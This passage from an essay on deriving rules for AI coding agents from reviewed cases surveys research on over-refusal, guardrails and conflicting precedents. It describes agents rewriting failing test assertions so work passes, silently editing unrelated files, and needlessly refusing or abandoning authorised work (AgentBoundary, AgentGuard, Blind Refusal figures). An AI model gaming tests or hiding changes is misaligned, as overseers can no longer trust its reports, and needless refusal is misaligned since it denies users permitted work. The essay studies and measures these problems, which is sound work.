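When the models received only the examples and a question about a new number, they showed little sign of the size principle and tended to answer that the program would produce almost anything. Llama 3 8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, while people did so for 24%. When the prompt also listed the relevant properties of each number, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, GPT-4o narrowed its answers roughly as people do. The other models improved less consistently. GPT-4o had identified these properties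 correctly when the researchers asked about them directly, so its problem was in applying them. The columns in the coding log serve the same purpose as this longer prompt, since they list the features of an act for a model to consider.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested the opposite case. They showed eight models only legal play in versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and asked them to state the rules. Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. Other rules were invented, such as one for a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one invented chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while models that reason at length before answering scored below 25%.

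The title of the paper is stronger than this comparison supports. Two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so size may explain part of the difference. The analysis of errors is more useful here. Models over-generalised from a few examples in 10–29% of failures, depending on the game and the model. In one blackjack game, for instance, a pair of cards in different suits lost automatically, and a model concluded that every pair did. The most common error, at 40–61% of failures, was applying arithmetic where it did not belong. Accuracy on several invented rules rose by 20–40% when the researchers gave models worked examples and a limit on length, and made them list the relevant items, propose rules and check them.

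Labelled examples of both kinds make the task easier in principle, but a model may still fail to state the right rule. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used 112 rules that determined which coloured shapes counted as, say, "wudsy". For each rule, a model labelled about 75 shapes in small sets and saw the correct answers for all the earlier sets. On the 34 rules that combined features with words like "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of shapes correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. On the other 78, which involved comparisons such as "the same colour as a triangle", it scored 73.7%, compared with 79.2% for people.

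Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to write down the rule as well. It still labelled 93.4% of the later shapes correctly under the 34 simpler rules, but its final statement matched the true rule in only 15 of those 34 cases, and in none of the other 78. When the true rule was "blue circles", it wrote "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels it had seen. A Bayesian program with built-in logical concepts recovered 28 of the 34 simpler rules. Nobody has comparable figures for people's written rules. But a model that judges new acts well may still write a poor policy, and a company can easily test the two abilities separately.

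Models newer than GPT-4 still show a similar gap. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built HERO'S JOURNEY, a text game in which a model reads accounts of earlier heroes who each defeated a guardian. It must work out how a guardian's class and role determine which weapon to buy or which steps to take, and then play the game. A player who always wins on the first attempt scores 1, and one who fails or has to try every option scores 0. The table shows the highest score among six models on each task, beside the human average.

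| How class and role determine the answer | Weapon, best model | Weapon, people | Steps, best model | Steps, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Each controls a separate feature | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Class decides what role controls | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| One special role overrides class | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The human averages come from only seven people, and the models were mostly small or medium-sized, so the table is a poor guide to how the best current systems compare with people. It does show that the same models can be good at choosing an object and bad at working out a procedure. Models also won without being able to state the rule. On the weapon task with an overriding role, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for play but zero for explaining the rule. No model scored above 0.42 for its explanation, while all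 the human participants explained the rule correctly. On another weapon task, the models did better when copying a weapon from the earlier accounts was more likely to win, so some of their success probably involved no rule at all.

None of these researchers tested a model on a record made up only of violations. The override tasks come closest to what a reader of the coding log needs to learn, because permission works like a special role that can change the usual verdict. Zheng and colleagues made sure the examples were enough to identify each rule. The special role had to appear with at least two classes, since otherwise a player could not tell whether the role or the class was responsible. Each class also had to appear with an ordinary role. When they removed some of these examples, scores on the override tasks fell, but doubling a sufficient set of examples did not raise scores further.

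By the same standard, even the full coding log contains too few allowed changes. Case B is the only authorised change that a reviewer has allowed, so the log doesn't show whether permission excuses unauthorised-looking changes in general or only changes to tests. One more allowed case, with permission to edit a non-test file, would help answer that more than another dozen violations like Case A.

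## Limiting induced rules that forbid too much

A company with only one allowed act in its log can still check whether a rule forbids too much. It can describe acts the rule should permit, without waiting for an agent to perform them, and see whether the rule permits them.

### Measuring overbreadth

A fair test uses acts that played no part in writing the rule, and it produces two error rates:

- The miss rate is the share of new violations that the rule permits.
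- The overbreadth rate is the share of allowed acts that the rule forbids.

A rule against everything misses nothing, and a rule against nothing is never overbroad, so neither figure means much alone.

The overbreadth rate depends heavily on which allowed acts the tester chooses. Suppose our coding agent does 1,000 acceptable jobs in a month, including 20 in which the user asks it to replace a test. The rule "never change a test" blocks those 20 jobs and no others. Its overbreadth rate is 2% on a random sample of acceptable work, but 100% on the jobs that most resemble the violation in Case A. The first figure estimates how much acceptable work the rule will block, and the second shows whether the rule separates violations from similar acts that are fine.

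The coding log provides a small test set. On the cautious reading, it establishes that seven combinations of factors are violations and four are allowed. We can test some simple rules on all 11.

| Rule | Violations caught, of 7 | Allowed acts forbidden, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never change your own test | 5 | 2 |
| Never change your own test without permission | 4 | 0 |
| Never leave a change unreported | 7 | 0 |
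| Never make a change without permission | 5 | 0 |

Adding "without permission" to the first rule stops it from forbidding too much but makes it miss one more violation, in which the agent has permission but also edits an unrelated file and does not report it. The rule about reporting gets everything right, although it also forbids Case F, which is undecided in the log on this reading. The last rule looks harmless only because all four allowed combinations involve permission. It would stop the agent from making any edit that the user had not specifically approved. The company would discover this only by adding a case in which an act was allowed without permission.

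### Matched tasks

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, build test sets of this kind for agents that use tools. They start with an overtly harmful task and have a language model write three variants that keep the same tools and workflow. One disguises the forbidden act as routine work, one is plainly harmless, and one looks risky but is fully authorised. An agent that reacts to alarming words will tend to fail the authorised task and carry out the disguised one. The researchers tested 17 systems on 1,000 of these task families.

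| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The first column reflects both over-refusal and lack of skill, since an agent can fail an authorised task because it is unable to do it. Caution seems to explain much of the failure, because the uncensored version of Qwen completed more than twice as many of the same tasks as the other version, though it also carried out far more forbidden acts. But Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the disguised tasks and completed twice as much authorised work, so GPT-5.5's low completion rate was not necessary for its safety.

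Separating refusal from inability requires reading what the agent did. Yang and colleagues count a failure as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step when a safe way to finish was still available. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), another test of tool-using agents, uses a judge model to decide whether a refusal was justified when fixed checks of policy and authorisation can't resolve the case.

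Matched tasks also show when a safeguard makes an agent more cautious but no more discerning. GuardAgent, an earlier system, writes a program that checks each proposed use of a tool. With GPT-5.5, it raised safety on the disguised tasks from 99.5% to 99.9%, but completion of the authorised ones fell from 28.7% to 18.2%. Yang and colleagues instead trained a small model to revise the agent's reasoning just before each action. Its training examples included unsafe acts, needless refusals, and reasoning that needed no correction. Completion rose to 57.8%, with no change in safety on the disguised tasks. Across all four types of task, however, safety fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

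### Writing the exception into the rule

A designer can also try to prevent overbreadth when writing the rule. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, turn recorded failures of coding agents into rules with five fields. Their main example is very close to Case A. A user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent edits a failing assertion (the line that states what result the test expects) and leaves the bug in place. AgentGuard first records the context, the action, the outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of the work. It then writes this rule:

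- **When:** the task requires a fix to the source code and the test exposes the bug.
- **Do not:** change the assertion to get past the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly requires correcting the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
- **Apply at:** changes to the project and validation.

The "When" and "Unless" fields keep the rule from banning all test edits. If the failing test in Case E exposed a real bug, the rule forbids the agent's edit, because reporting the change is not an exception. The rule permits the authorised rewriting in Case F, so a separate rule would have to cover the agent's failure to report it.

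AgentGuard learns only from failures, so it can't copy the exception from an allowed case like B. It has to work out from the task's instructions when the same action would be legitimate. This is easy when the user has said something about tests, but harder when the exception depends on a custom that nobody mentioned.

Dai and Wang extracted 461 findings from 461 failures and merged them into 15 rules. They let a general rule replace a specific one only if it covered the same cases, kept the specific rule's exceptions, and restricted no additional legitimate behaviour. Before acting, the agent loads only the rules for the kind of work it is about to do. The rules are advice in its prompt, so the agent can ignore them.

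Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other tasks, each containing legitimate work and one trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Outcome, as a share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
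| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

A full success required the agent to handle the trap, finish the legitimate work and do nothing abnormal. The rules raised the rate of full success by 13 points despite the new refusals. The seven-point fall in completed work could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the loss could also be serious.

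Over-refusal rose by 19 points, while completion fell by only seven. Even without the rules, the agent left legitimate work incomplete in 153 runs, compared with 174 with them. Over-refusal accounts for 58 of the 174, and other causes account for the remaining 116. The rules thus seem to have prevented some ordinary failures while adding needless refusals.

The reviewers also judged that the rules had prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs, though in 29 of these the agent also left legitimate work undone. In another 26 runs, they judged that the rules had prevented legitimate work without making anything safer. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a rule has applied, which the "Instead" field is meant to do.

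These results have some weaknesses. Reviewers could see which condition they were judging because the records included the text of the rules. Three people judged every run and agreed closely, but they may have had the same expectations. All the runs used one code repository. Every task contained a trap, so the 19.3% doesn't measure how often the rules would interfere with a company's ordinary jobs, where the overbreadth rate could be much lower.

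The experiment also had no condition with irrelevant rules, so some of the benefit may have come from just telling the agent to be careful. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites an earlier finding that randomly sampled rules helped coding agents about as much as rules that people had selected. A fair comparison would give a third group of agents 15 rules of similar length and tone on unrelated matters.

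### Waiting for enough evidence

AgentGuard can add a rule based on a single failure. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system. A guardrail model decides whether to allow or refuse each proposed act, and users report some of its mistakes. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules. A rule may recommend allowing something, so reports of needless refusals can directly correct overly broad prohibitions. One rule from the experiments permits people in confidential jobs to share public information such as conference schedules.

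LiSA decides whether to use a broad rule by estimating its accuracy on future cases. It calls this unknown accuracy θ and at first treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s cases that support the rule and c that contradict it, θ has the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

LiSA then takes the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability. If no case has contradicted the rule, the probability that θ is below some value x is x^(s+1), and the bound is therefore

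0.05^(1/(s+1)).

One supporting case gives a bound of √0.05, or about 0.22, and ten give about 0.76. (A less strict 10% quantile would give 0.32 and 0.81.) A simple success rate would be 100% in both situations, despite the difference in evidence. LiSA uses a broad rule only when the bound reaches 0.55. Four supporting cases give 0.549, just below the threshold, so a rule needs five. If one case has contradicted the rule, it needs about seven supporting cases.

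The bound is less strict than it looks because the count of supporting cases includes the reports the model used to write the rule. For a new rule, the count also includes every report in that day's batch whose correct verdict matches the rule's, even if the report is about something else. Five unrelated reports of needless refusals could therefore qualify a new permissive rule at once. The count becomes better evidence later, as users report on decisions the guardrail made after seeing the rule.

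#### Local rules for mixed verdicts

Even a well-supported broad rule can fail near the boundary between allowed and forbidden cases. For example, colleagues may usually share information to coordinate their work, but they may not share a client's insurance details with someone who doesn't need to know them. LiSA looks for groups of similar cases that include both verdicts and writes local rules listing the facts that distinguish the allowed cases from the forbidden ones. It gives these rules to the guardrail no matter how few cases support them, because withholding them would hide the boundary.

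Cases A and B in our log would form such a group, since the agent rewrote a test in both but the verdicts differ. The cases also differ in permission, silence and ease of undoing the change, and a local rule could list all three without showing which mattered. One of Kim and colleagues' examples has this problem. It concerns telling others that someone attended a lecture, and it sensibly distinguishes public lectures from meetings of fringe groups. But it also lists as a decisive difference that one speaker "expressed concern" while another "shared her growing fears". A court would not accept that as a ground for distinguishing two cases.

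#### Results with correct and incorrect reports

Kim and colleagues simulated five or ten days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions. They scored each method by macro-F1 over the two verdicts, "allow" and "refuse". In the second column of results, each reported verdict had a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Method | Correct reports | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base guardrail, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
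| Similar past cases, no rules | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules alone | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the evidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| Full LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The broad-rules method is adapted from an earlier system called ReasoningBank. Having any general rules accounted for most of the gain over the base guardrail. Local rules added less, and removing them from LiSA lowered its score to 0.931. The evidence threshold made little difference to the average score when every report was correct, but raised it by about six points when a fifth of the reports were wrong. A threshold based on the simple success rate scored only 0.883 in that condition.

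When reports were wrong, showing the guardrail similar past cases worked slightly better than giving it broad rules alone. A mistaken report shown as a case affects only decisions on similar acts, whereas a rule drawn from it can affect many others. A company that doubts its reviewers' consistency therefore has some reason to wait until several precedents agree before drawing a rule from them.

The quality of the rules also depended on the model that wrote them. When a much weaker model wrote them, LiSA's macro-F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.915, below the score for the stronger model's broad rules alone. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals, because macro-F1 combines both kinds of error. LiSA can set separate thresholds for permissive and restrictive rules, but Kim and colleagues say they have not shown that this controls the balance between the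 two kinds of error.

### Rules that are too specific or too abstract

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses rules at two points. After an agent uses a tool, one set of rules checks whether the action has caused an incident and specifies how to contain the damage. The system then writes a guardrail rule to block similar plans. In most of the experiments, the researchers wrote the incident rules themselves. They also had GPT-5 write them from a description of the agent and its tools, three example rules and some risky tasks, and used the results without correction.

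| Agent | Incidents detected with hand-written rules | With GPT-5's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Household robot, simulated | 100% | 96.0% |
| Web browsing | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The percentages for web browsing come from fewer than 50 incidents, so the difference is only two or three cases. GPT-5 did worst on coding, where some of the dangers, such as biased or insecure code, are harder to describe than a household accident.

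Some of GPT-5's rules were too specific and others too abstract. "Put metal fork in microwave" missed other dangerous objects, while "microwave may cause a fire hazard" didn't make clear which behaviour was risky and led to more false alarms. Stone found the same choices of generality in *Donoghue*. A useful rule about metal objects lies between GPT-5's two rules, and the model could derive it from the reason the fork was dangerous.

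The hand-written rules raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. Fifty of these were household tasks, such as microwaving a potato, chosen to resemble dangerous ones. This is a small test, since a rule set that wrongly stopped 5% of such household tasks would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50. The other 35 were browser tasks, which are weaker evidence because the agent completed only eight of them. Xiao and colleagues don't report a false-alarm count for GPT-5's rules, so it is unknown how overbroad those were.

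A rule can also become too broad in the step from detecting an incident to preventing the next one. In one example, an agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The incident rule checks whether the file is sensitive. The guardrail rule, which has to evaluate the plan before the agent acts, blocks any copying from system directories to user folders, including copying a harmless system file.

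The new guardrail rules prevented repeated incidents. When the researchers ran 100 coding tasks three times, adding or refining rules after each incident, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. But all the tasks were risky, so a rule forbidding every action would have done just as well. To show that the rules still allowed safe actions, the researchers would have needed to run safe tasks with the same tools in each round.

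A rule that was the right breadth when written can become unnecessary later. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures of a coding agent on a newer model, with and without the fixes that had followed them. The newer model finished four of the tasks, and in three of these the failure did not return even without its fix. This was one person's repository, with three runs per condition, so the proportion means little. A rule that no longer prevents failures can still block legitimate work, and a company can find such rules by occasionally testing its agents without them.

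### Whether models apply written exceptions

An "Unless" field helps only if the model applies it correctly. In *SafePyramid* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues gave models conversations and long safety policies, and asked which rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5 identified the exact set of broken rules 54.0% of the time when the rules were independent, but 35.3% of the time when the researchers added exceptions and rules that applied only under certain conditions. The policies also grew from about 16 rules to 29, so exceptions were not the only added difficulty.

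A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to match it and overlook other facts that ruled it out. A coding agent might do this by treating a user's remark that a test "looks old" as permission to replace it. GPT-5.5 did much better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant policy text, finding the exact set in 51.5% of the conversations with exceptions. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out which clauses affected which rules. This supports AgentGuard's practice of storing each exception beside its prohibition.

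When nobody has written down an exception, models often make the opposite mistake and apply the rule too strictly. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), people were more willing to depart from a policy when the breach was more trivial, such as paying one cent over a price limit, but models overwhelmingly refused. Refusing makes sense if the limit is strict, but the person who set it may have had no view about going one cent over.

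### Blind refusal

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied unwritten exceptions with much higher stakes. They call a rule defeated when something undermines its claim to be obeyed. The authority may be illegitimate, the rule may be unjust or absurd, someone may be applying it unfairly, or a sound and fairly applied rule may admit a justified exception. The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests for help in getting around a rule, including some about good rules as a control. They kept only cases in which the injustice would be obvious to an impartial reader, and gave them to 18 model configurations.

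The models declined to give the requested help in 14,650 of 19,430 responses about defeated rules (75.4%), including replies that offered only sympathy or other options. They helped with 24.6% of these requests but only 4.2% of the controls, so their responses depended to some extent on whether the rule deserved obedience. Of the four groups, they helped least often with requests for justified exceptions, at 22.7%.

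Many of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, which gives a model another reason to refuse. But models still declined 59.6% of the time when the request did not call for such knowledge. Greater permissiveness did not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with the highest share of requests about defeated rules (58.0%), but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade good rules.

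In 57.5% of replies about defeated rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they often refused anyway. Pattison and colleagues infer that a model's ability to reason about a rule does not control what it does. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because human reviewers found that the judge model credited replies with such reasoning too readily. A model may also accept that a rule is unfair and still have a good reason to decline, such as the legal risk to the user. The judge noted an independent harm like this in about 70% of the unhelpful replies, though probably too often.

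*Blind Refusal* therefore supports only the conclusion that a model might not act on a good reason to set a rule aside, even when it can describe that reason. A company shouldn't assume that an agent will use common sense to soften an overbroad rule. But the models in this study did not infer the rules from past cases, they had only the user's word for the facts, and no one with authority over the rules had granted an exception. In Case B, the user who wanted the test replaced was entitled to permit it, so refusing would have been a much simpler mistake than refusing to help a tenant evade an unjust landlord.

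## Ties and conflicts between past cases

People use the word "tie" for three situations that call for different remedies. In one, past cases on both sides resemble the new one, but none of them is binding. Case F is an example if we read the log cautiously. The agent silently rewrote its test with the user's permission, so F resembles both Case B, where permission excused a rewrite, and Case C, where permission did not excuse a silent edit. The reviewer can decide F either way without contradicting either case.

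Sometimes two precedents bind a new case in opposite directions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example about trade secrets. The first company had taken security measures and won its case, although it had told outsiders the secret and anyone could work it out from the product. The second company had taken the same measures and told nobody, and its competitor had deceived it, yet it lost. A third company now sues. It took security measures and its competitor deceived it, but it had told outsiders the secret, and its product also gives the secret away. Its case is stronger than the first company's and weaker than the second's, so the result model requires it both to win and to lose.

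A reviewer may also have recorded the wrong verdict or left out a fact. Such a mistake can make precedents conflict, but it can go unnoticed if no other case contradicts it.

### A second verdict on the same facts

Suppose another reviewer adds Case G to the log, with the same facts as Case A. The agent silently rewrote its own test, and the change was easy to undo. This reviewer allowed it. The only factor in the agent's favour is that the change was easy to undo, so that must be the reason for the verdict.

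The table shows what the log now requires, assuming that the reason in Case C was the silence and the unrelated edit together.

| New act | If A's reason was rewriting and silence | If A's reason was rewriting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of A and G | conflict | conflict |
| D | violation | violation |
| E | allowed | conflict |
| F | open | open |

D is still a violation because the agent also edited an unrelated file. The reviewer in G decided that ease of undoing outweighed the rewriting and the silence, but G involved no unrelated edit. The decision in D must therefore follow Case A rather than G.

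G has a larger effect on E. The agent in E has the same excuse as the agent in G, and one fault fewer because it reported its rewrite. A reviewer who follows G must therefore allow E. Case A contradicts this only if the ruling there was based on the rewriting alone.

On the cautious reading, G creates a conflict in only one of the 32 combinations of factors, but it also classifies five previously open combinations as allowed. One of the five is a silent, unauthorised change that is easy to undo and involves neither a test nor an unrelated file. If the reviewer in G clicked the wrong button, these five verdicts could do more harm than the visible conflict, because nothing else in the log contradicts them.

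G may be a slip, but the two reviewers may instead disagree about how much reversibility matters, or the log may have no column for the fact that distinguished the cases. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) gives the example of two homicide cases with identical recorded facts and opposite verdicts, where one defendant was a minor. A company should correct a slip, add a column for a missing fact, and have someone with authority settle a disagreement. The log alone doesn't show which of these is needed.

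The company can at least find conflicts early. Suppose a past violation and a past allowed act both bind the decision on a new act. The new act then has all the faults that led to the violation verdict, and the allowed act had all the faults of the new act. The new act also has all the excuses that led the past act to be allowed, and the violation had all the excuses of the new act. The allowed act was therefore at least as bad as the violation, so the two precedents already contradicted each other before the new act occurred. A program can catch such conflicts by comparing each verdict with the earlier ones as soon as a reviewer enters it, while she still remembers the case.

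### How often records conflict

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) applied the result model to several datasets, treating each row as a precedent. They called a row consistent if no other row required the opposite outcome. They estimated which outcome each fact supported from the data, using either simple correlations or logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all the facts together.

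| Dataset | Rows | Consistent, by correlation | Consistent, by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Welfare claims | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| University admissions | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |

The COMPAS data record whether people arrested in the United States reoffended within two years. Of the 5,873 rows, 5,400 conflict with at least one other, and a few unusual people cause most of the conflicts. For example, a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend. Under the result model, nobody with a weaker record should have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. Accurate data can contain such conflicts, because one person's conduct sets no precedent for another's. When the researchers reduced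 the data to age and earlier offences and replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a fixed rule, all 907 remaining rows were consistent.

Conflicts can appear even when every verdict is correct, as in the welfare data. A formula determines who receives an invented benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. Distance therefore counts for some claims and against others, but the result model requires it to always count the same way. The data became fully consistent after the researchers removed distance, patient type and sex, and adjusted the formula to match.

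These percentages are a reason for a company to check the columns in its log before blaming its reviewers for conflicts. If a factor helps the agent in some settings and hurts it in others, the log will contain conflicts that no reviewer caused. The percentages can't be used to predict how often a company's own reviewers will contradict each other, because the datasets are mostly synthetic or record events rather than verdicts.

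### Ranking by authority and date

Courts can resolve a conflict by asking who decided each precedent and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, set out a procedure for common-law systems, where higher courts bind lower ones. A court with a new case takes these steps:

1. It collects the relevant earlier decisions of courts that bind it.
2. It discards any decision that a court with the power to do so has since overruled.
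3. It discards any decision that its own court made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent.
4. From what is left, it takes the decisions of the highest court and follows the latest.

The procedure gives a single answer unless the top-ranked decisions conflict and are simultaneous. Di Florio and colleagues suggest treating decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, since neither court could have read the other's reasons.

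In the 2025 modal logic, a precedent regains its force if the decision that overruled it was *per incuriam*, meaning made in ignorance of precedent. A decision that ignored a precedent is not *per incuriam* if another court had already overruled that precedent. A program must therefore trace each decision back through the precedents that applied to it. In the paper's main example, four of six relevant precedents favour the plaintiff, but the defendant wins. Two of the six come from courts too low to bind, the Supreme Court has overruled another, and one was *per incuriam*. That leaves one precedent for each side, and the defendant's comes from the higher court.

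How this applies to Cases A and G depends on whether reviewers bind one another. Suppose they do, and G came later. The reviewer in G should have followed Case A, so her verdict was *per incuriam*, and the next reviewer must ignore it and treat a repeat of the act as a violation. But a lower court may not ignore a higher court's decision, even one made *per incuriam*. If the agent ranks below the reviewers, it must follow G as their latest verdict and treat the same act as allowed. The next reviewer would then have to condemn something the agent did in good faith. A company can avoid this by having a senior reviewer overrule one of the two verdicts.

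The usual reason for preferring later decisions is that social, political or economic changes may affect how a court sees an old precedent. This reason makes sense for judgments decades apart, but it is much weaker for two reviewers who looked at similar jobs in the same month, because the later verdict is no more likely to be right.

### Adding no new contradiction

Horty's original rule requires each decision to keep the record consistent, which is impossible if the record is already inconsistent. Canavotto's rule, which follows a suggestion of Horty's and needs no dates or ranks, requires only that a decision add no *new* contradiction between reasons.

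Checking every pair of opposing reasons would take 2²⁶ comparisons with CATO's 26 factors, but she proves that a much shorter test is enough. It looks for two kinds of past case:

- A *defeater* went the other way, for a reason that is also present in the new case, even though the reason now proposed was present there too.
- A *supporter* went the same way, for a reason that the proposed reason includes, against at least all the opposing factors in the new case.

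A decision is forbidden only if it has a defeater and no supporter. Canavotto proves that this rule never forbids both outcomes, so its prohibitions are consistent even when past cases contradict each other.

Her example is about people who claim to have moved abroad for tax purposes. Mr A had a permanent job abroad but lost because he had spent only a month there. Mrs B also had a permanent job abroad and had spent only a month there, but she had opened a local bank account. She won because of her job. The two decisions contradict each other. Mr C has a permanent job abroad, has spent a month there and still owns a house in his home country. Mr A's case defeats his claim, and Mrs B's does not support it because she had no such house, so Mr C must lose.

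The test handles D in the same way. Case A defeats any decision to allow D, and G can't support one because the agent in G did not edit an unrelated file. On the cautious reading, E must be allowed. For a repeat of A and G, one past case defeats each verdict and one supports it, so the reviewer may choose either.

For acts like this, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This doesn't help when the numbers are equal. She also leaves open how to compare two verdicts when some reasons for one do better than the reasons for the other and some do worse. The larger problem for a company is that mistaken decisions still count under her rule. If G was decided wrongly, it still supports allowing every repeat and requires the reviewer to allow E.

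### Letting specific cases defeat general ones

Another approach, abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), treats past cases as arguments that attack one another. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2020) illustrate it with criminal law in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*. The default is "not guilty", which assumes no facts. A past conviction for homicide attacks the default. A past acquittal for homicide in self-defence attacks the conviction, because the acquittal includes the same facts plus self-defence.

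The program discards past cases with facts that are missing from the new one. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument whose attackers the accepted ones defeat, and so on. The verdict is the default if the program ends up accepting it, and the opposite otherwise. A new defendant who killed in self-defence is therefore not guilty, because the acquittal defeats the conviction that attacks the default. When all the most specific relevant cases agree and no two cases with the same facts have different verdicts, the program always gives the verdict of those most specific cases.

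The program behaves oddly when past cases disagree. Cases A and G have the same facts but opposite outcomes, so they attack each other and the program accepts neither. The default also fails, because one of the two cases attacks it and nothing has defeated that case. The program therefore gives any new case with the same facts the opposite of the default outcome. The same happens to D, which contains all the facts of A and G. If a company made "violation" its default out of caution, the program would allow D.

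Two changes fix this. AA-CBR ordinarily ignores which side a fact helps. Paulino-Passos and Toni therefore add versions of each case with some or all of the losing side's factors removed, because the winner would still have won without them. They also build the record starting with the least specific cases, and keep a case only if those already included predict the wrong verdict for it. That prediction can be wrong for at most one of two contradictory cases, so the program never keeps both. With both changes, D is a violation whichever default the company chooses, and a repeat of A and G gets the default verdict.

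Keeping only surprising cases also removes a flaw that lets the order of decisions change a verdict. Suppose the record contains convictions for homicide and for defamation, an acquittal for homicide in self-defence, and an acquittal for a defamatory statement that was true. A defendant with both charges and both defences is not guilty. But if the court first convicts someone who has both charges and only the self-defence argument, adding that case to the record makes the defendant with both defences guilty, even though the program already predicted the conviction. The revised program ignores that conviction because it was predictable, so the order doesn't matter. In a set of 32 real trade-secret cases, the researchers found that a lawyer could exploit the flaw in the original program by choosing which of two disputes to bring first.

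The revision's weakness is that it can preserve mistakes, because they are often surprising. If ten earlier cases point to a violation and a reviewer clicks "allowed" by accident, the program may discard the correct verdicts as uninformative and keep the error as an exception.

### Counting votes

A decision-maker who worries mainly about mistakes in past verdicts can find the cases most similar to the new one and follow the majority. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the majority of three verdicts on the same facts is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and the majority of five about 94%. The gain disappears if the reviewers copy one another or share a misunderstanding.

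Voting on merely similar cases is riskier because similarity doesn't show whether a difference makes an act better or worse. D differs from A and from G by one factor, the unrelated edit, so its two nearest cases are tied. Adding the third nearest, Case C, makes D a violation by two votes to one. But if two more reviewers had allowed acts identical to G, the vote among the four nearest cases would be three to one for allowing D. None of the three allowed acts included an unrelated edit, and the reviewers who allowed them might all have condemned D.

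Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, avoid this problem by consulting only precedents that apply under the result model. They treat each one as uncertain evidence, learn from data how reliable it is, and combine the evidence into a verdict with a confidence score. As a rough illustration, suppose two reviewers who are right 80% of the time call an act a violation, and a third who is right 95% of the time allows it. Their odds of being right are 4 to 1, 4 to 1 and 19 to 1. If both verdicts were equally likely at the start, the combined odds favour allowing the act by 19 to 16, a probability of about 54%. The more reliable reviewer outweighs the other two, but the score shows that the decision is close. Like simple voting, this method assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent.

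### Abstaining

A system can also abstain when past cases conflict. Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), the program that divides trade-secret cases into issues, looks for past cases with the same factors when some factors on an issue favor each side. If those cases had different outcomes, IBP tries to explain the exceptions by other facts, and abstains if it can't. If the cases were A and G, it would have to abstain, because their recorded facts are identical.

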